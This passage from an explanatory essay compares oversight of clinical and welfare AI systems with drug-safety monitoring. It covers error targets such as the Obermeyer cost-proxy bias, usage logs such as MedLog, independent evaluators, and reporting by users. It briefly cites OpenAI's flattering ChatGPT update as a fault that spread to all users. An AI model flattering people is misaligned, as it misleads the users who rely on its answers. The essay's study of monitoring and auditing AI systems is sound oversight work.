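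Balendran and colleagues would keep the periodic safety report but base it on repeated tests with new data. A hospital can also test each new version of a model on a fixed set of cases with known answers. Testing gets harder if the hospital uses a second AI model to check the first, because both can change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends regularly testing the checking model on cases clinicians have labelled. Those cases gradually become less typical of current patients, so clinicians should also review new ones, including some in which the checking model rejected the first model's output.

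Many hospitals use the same drug, and its label names the active ingredient, but two benefits agencies may not know that their suppliers built on the same language model. As explained earlier, disproportionality analysis cannot detect a fault that every product shares. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the whole industry predicts cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost, so the comparison could not have revealed that cost was a poor measure of need.

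However, when one institution finds a fault in a shared model, others can benefit, but only if someone tells them and they know which model they have. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and confirmed the bias. Few hospitals could have run such a large test.

### Disagreement about what counts as an error

Drug assessors may disagree about whether a medicine caused a seizure, but hardly anyone disputes that the seizure was harmful. With AI, people often disagree about what the right answer would have been. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. All three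 models performed reasonably well, and a health system could defend any of these targets. A health system that only wanted to find its most expensive patients might not consider the original algorithm faulty.

This makes a fault harder to recognise and detection lag harder to measure, because people may disagree about whether there was a fault. Babic and colleagues propose that the FDA recommend performance measures for medical devices after consulting manufacturers. An institution could also state in advance what its system should predict and what result would count as failure. Critics might still object to the target, but the institution could not change it after a bad result.

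### Institutions that gain from the error

A drug company can also profit from a harmful medicine, but doctors and patients can report the harm directly to a separate regulator. A benefits agency often chooses the software, makes the decisions and handles the first complaints itself. It loses money on wrongful approvals but may save money on wrongful denials. In Michigan, the agency also charged penalties on top of the benefits it reclaimed. Such an agency has little reason to look for wrongful denials, and, as noted earlier, a reporting deadline can discourage it further.

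In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that institutions may also use secrecy to serve themselves. They accept that disclosure can sometimes reveal trade secrets or help applicants cheat, as institutions often say. But publishing how often a system makes each kind of mistake, overall and for each group, creates neither problem. If the errors mostly run in one direction or differ greatly between groups, Cofone and Strandburg would presume that the institution should disclose more unless it can justify the pattern.

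Some imbalances between types of error are reasonable. A cancer-screening tool should probably raise more false alarms than it misses cancers, and Escher and Banovic argue that a benefits screener should err towards telling people to apply. Selective labels are a more serious weakness because they can hide one type of error. A bank can accurately report its bad loans without knowing how many good borrowers it refused.

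*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes that evaluators be financially independent of the organisations using the system, and that regulators set the evaluators' reporting duties before deployment. It also proposes acting on severity instead of the number of incidents, so one very serious case could trigger an investigation. That would help with systems that get too few reports for disproportionality analysis. Independence does not guarantee access to information, though, as Australia's Ombudsman found when officials withheld information about Robodebt.

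### Where AI is easier to monitor

Software can record every use, which provides the total number of uses that drug databases lack. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, a standard record designed for this purpose. Each time a medical AI model runs, MedLog records the model's version, who or what called it, the patient concerned, the input and the output. Hospitals can add the patient's outcome and any feedback later.

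Such a log counts decisions, so reviewers can tell whether 12 complaints came from 400 decisions or 40,000. Repeated statistical tests need the same counts. The log also records when a supplier changed the model. MedLog makes a record even when the model fails partway through.

Noori and colleagues tried the log in four places. The largest trial, in New York, produced 2.9 million records on 791,319 patients in 244 days. In Bern, the log covered BEACON, a model that warns intensive-care staff when a patient's circulation or breathing may fail. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. Patients who later deteriorated had about as many first-hour alarms as patients who stayed stable, so the hospital stopped sending them to doctors.

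The log also showed a fault that clinicians could not report, because they could not see at the bedside that an alarm was missing. BEACON's estimate of risk fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory test increased from under two hours to over 22, even for patients who would deteriorate within eight hours.

Even a complete log can lack information needed to judge safety. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes may be delayed or stored elsewhere. If a bank refuses a loan, there is no repayment history to log. Balendran and colleagues point out that studying AI errors requires access to patients' records, while drug-safety studies can use data without names. MedLog lets hospitals record only a sample of cases in detail and delete old records, but this could leave too little evidence to trace an old fault.

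Drug assessors are cautious about giving a patient a suspected drug again because it could cause another injury, but an investigator with stored inputs can rerun a past AI decision without affecting anyone. Rerunning decisions can help show when a fault began and what caused it. If an applicant's score changes when the investigator alters only her nationality, then nationality affected the score. Balendran and colleagues also suggest checking each component separately, including the scanner and the software that prepares the image, because the fault may not be in the model.

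Changing one input can miss important biases, however. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, so an investigator who changed a patient's recorded race would have got the same score and might have concluded that the system was fair.

Correction can be faster too, because a supplier can update software for every user at once, while withdrawing a drug may take separate decisions in many countries. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to make the model predict a combination of health and cost, leaving the rest of it largely unchanged. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. But the manufacturer had not yet released the change when the study appeared, and planned to include it in a future version.

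Fast updates can also spread new faults to everyone at once, as OpenAI's flattering version of ChatGPT did. An update also doesn't help people the old version already harmed. But an institution with a good log can rerun past cases and identify the people who would now get a different result, which makes repair much more practical than it was for OxRec.

### Whether better reporting is enough

Babic and colleagues suggest that regulators may eventually need to move beyond case reports for AI devices. They give the example of a diabetes tool that reports a patient's risk as log odds, which most people cannot easily convert into a probability. Doctors could often misread the result even though the software works as designed, so there would be no malfunction to report. They discuss labels, similar to those on food, that explain how to use a device and describe the patients it was tested on. If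 the label showed that the tests covered only White men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a doctor treating young Black women in California would have reason to be careful. But a label cannot show when a device has become less accurate, so they would combine it with regular updates from manufacturers and users.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* argues for collecting reports from users, with the US system for reporting vaccine reactions as one model. Its reasoning is that developers cannot anticipate every way people will use a system, and that users notice problems nobody thought to test for. For example, posts on a ChatGPT forum about therapy, companionship and emotional support seem to have increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. An analyst could have seen this almost as it happened, but would have needed the company's own data to know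 how common such use was. Reports and usage logs would therefore be much more informative together. The paper presents reporting as a complement to other kinds of evaluation, not a replacement for them.

Reports work well for problems that users can recognise, and it would be a mistake to give up on them just because they miss so much else. Automatic monitoring can also miss problems, because someone has to choose what to measure. Neither reports from patients nor a monitor that checked costs would have found the bias in the health-risk algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they had the scores, the costs and the medical records, and checked whether cost was a good measure of need.
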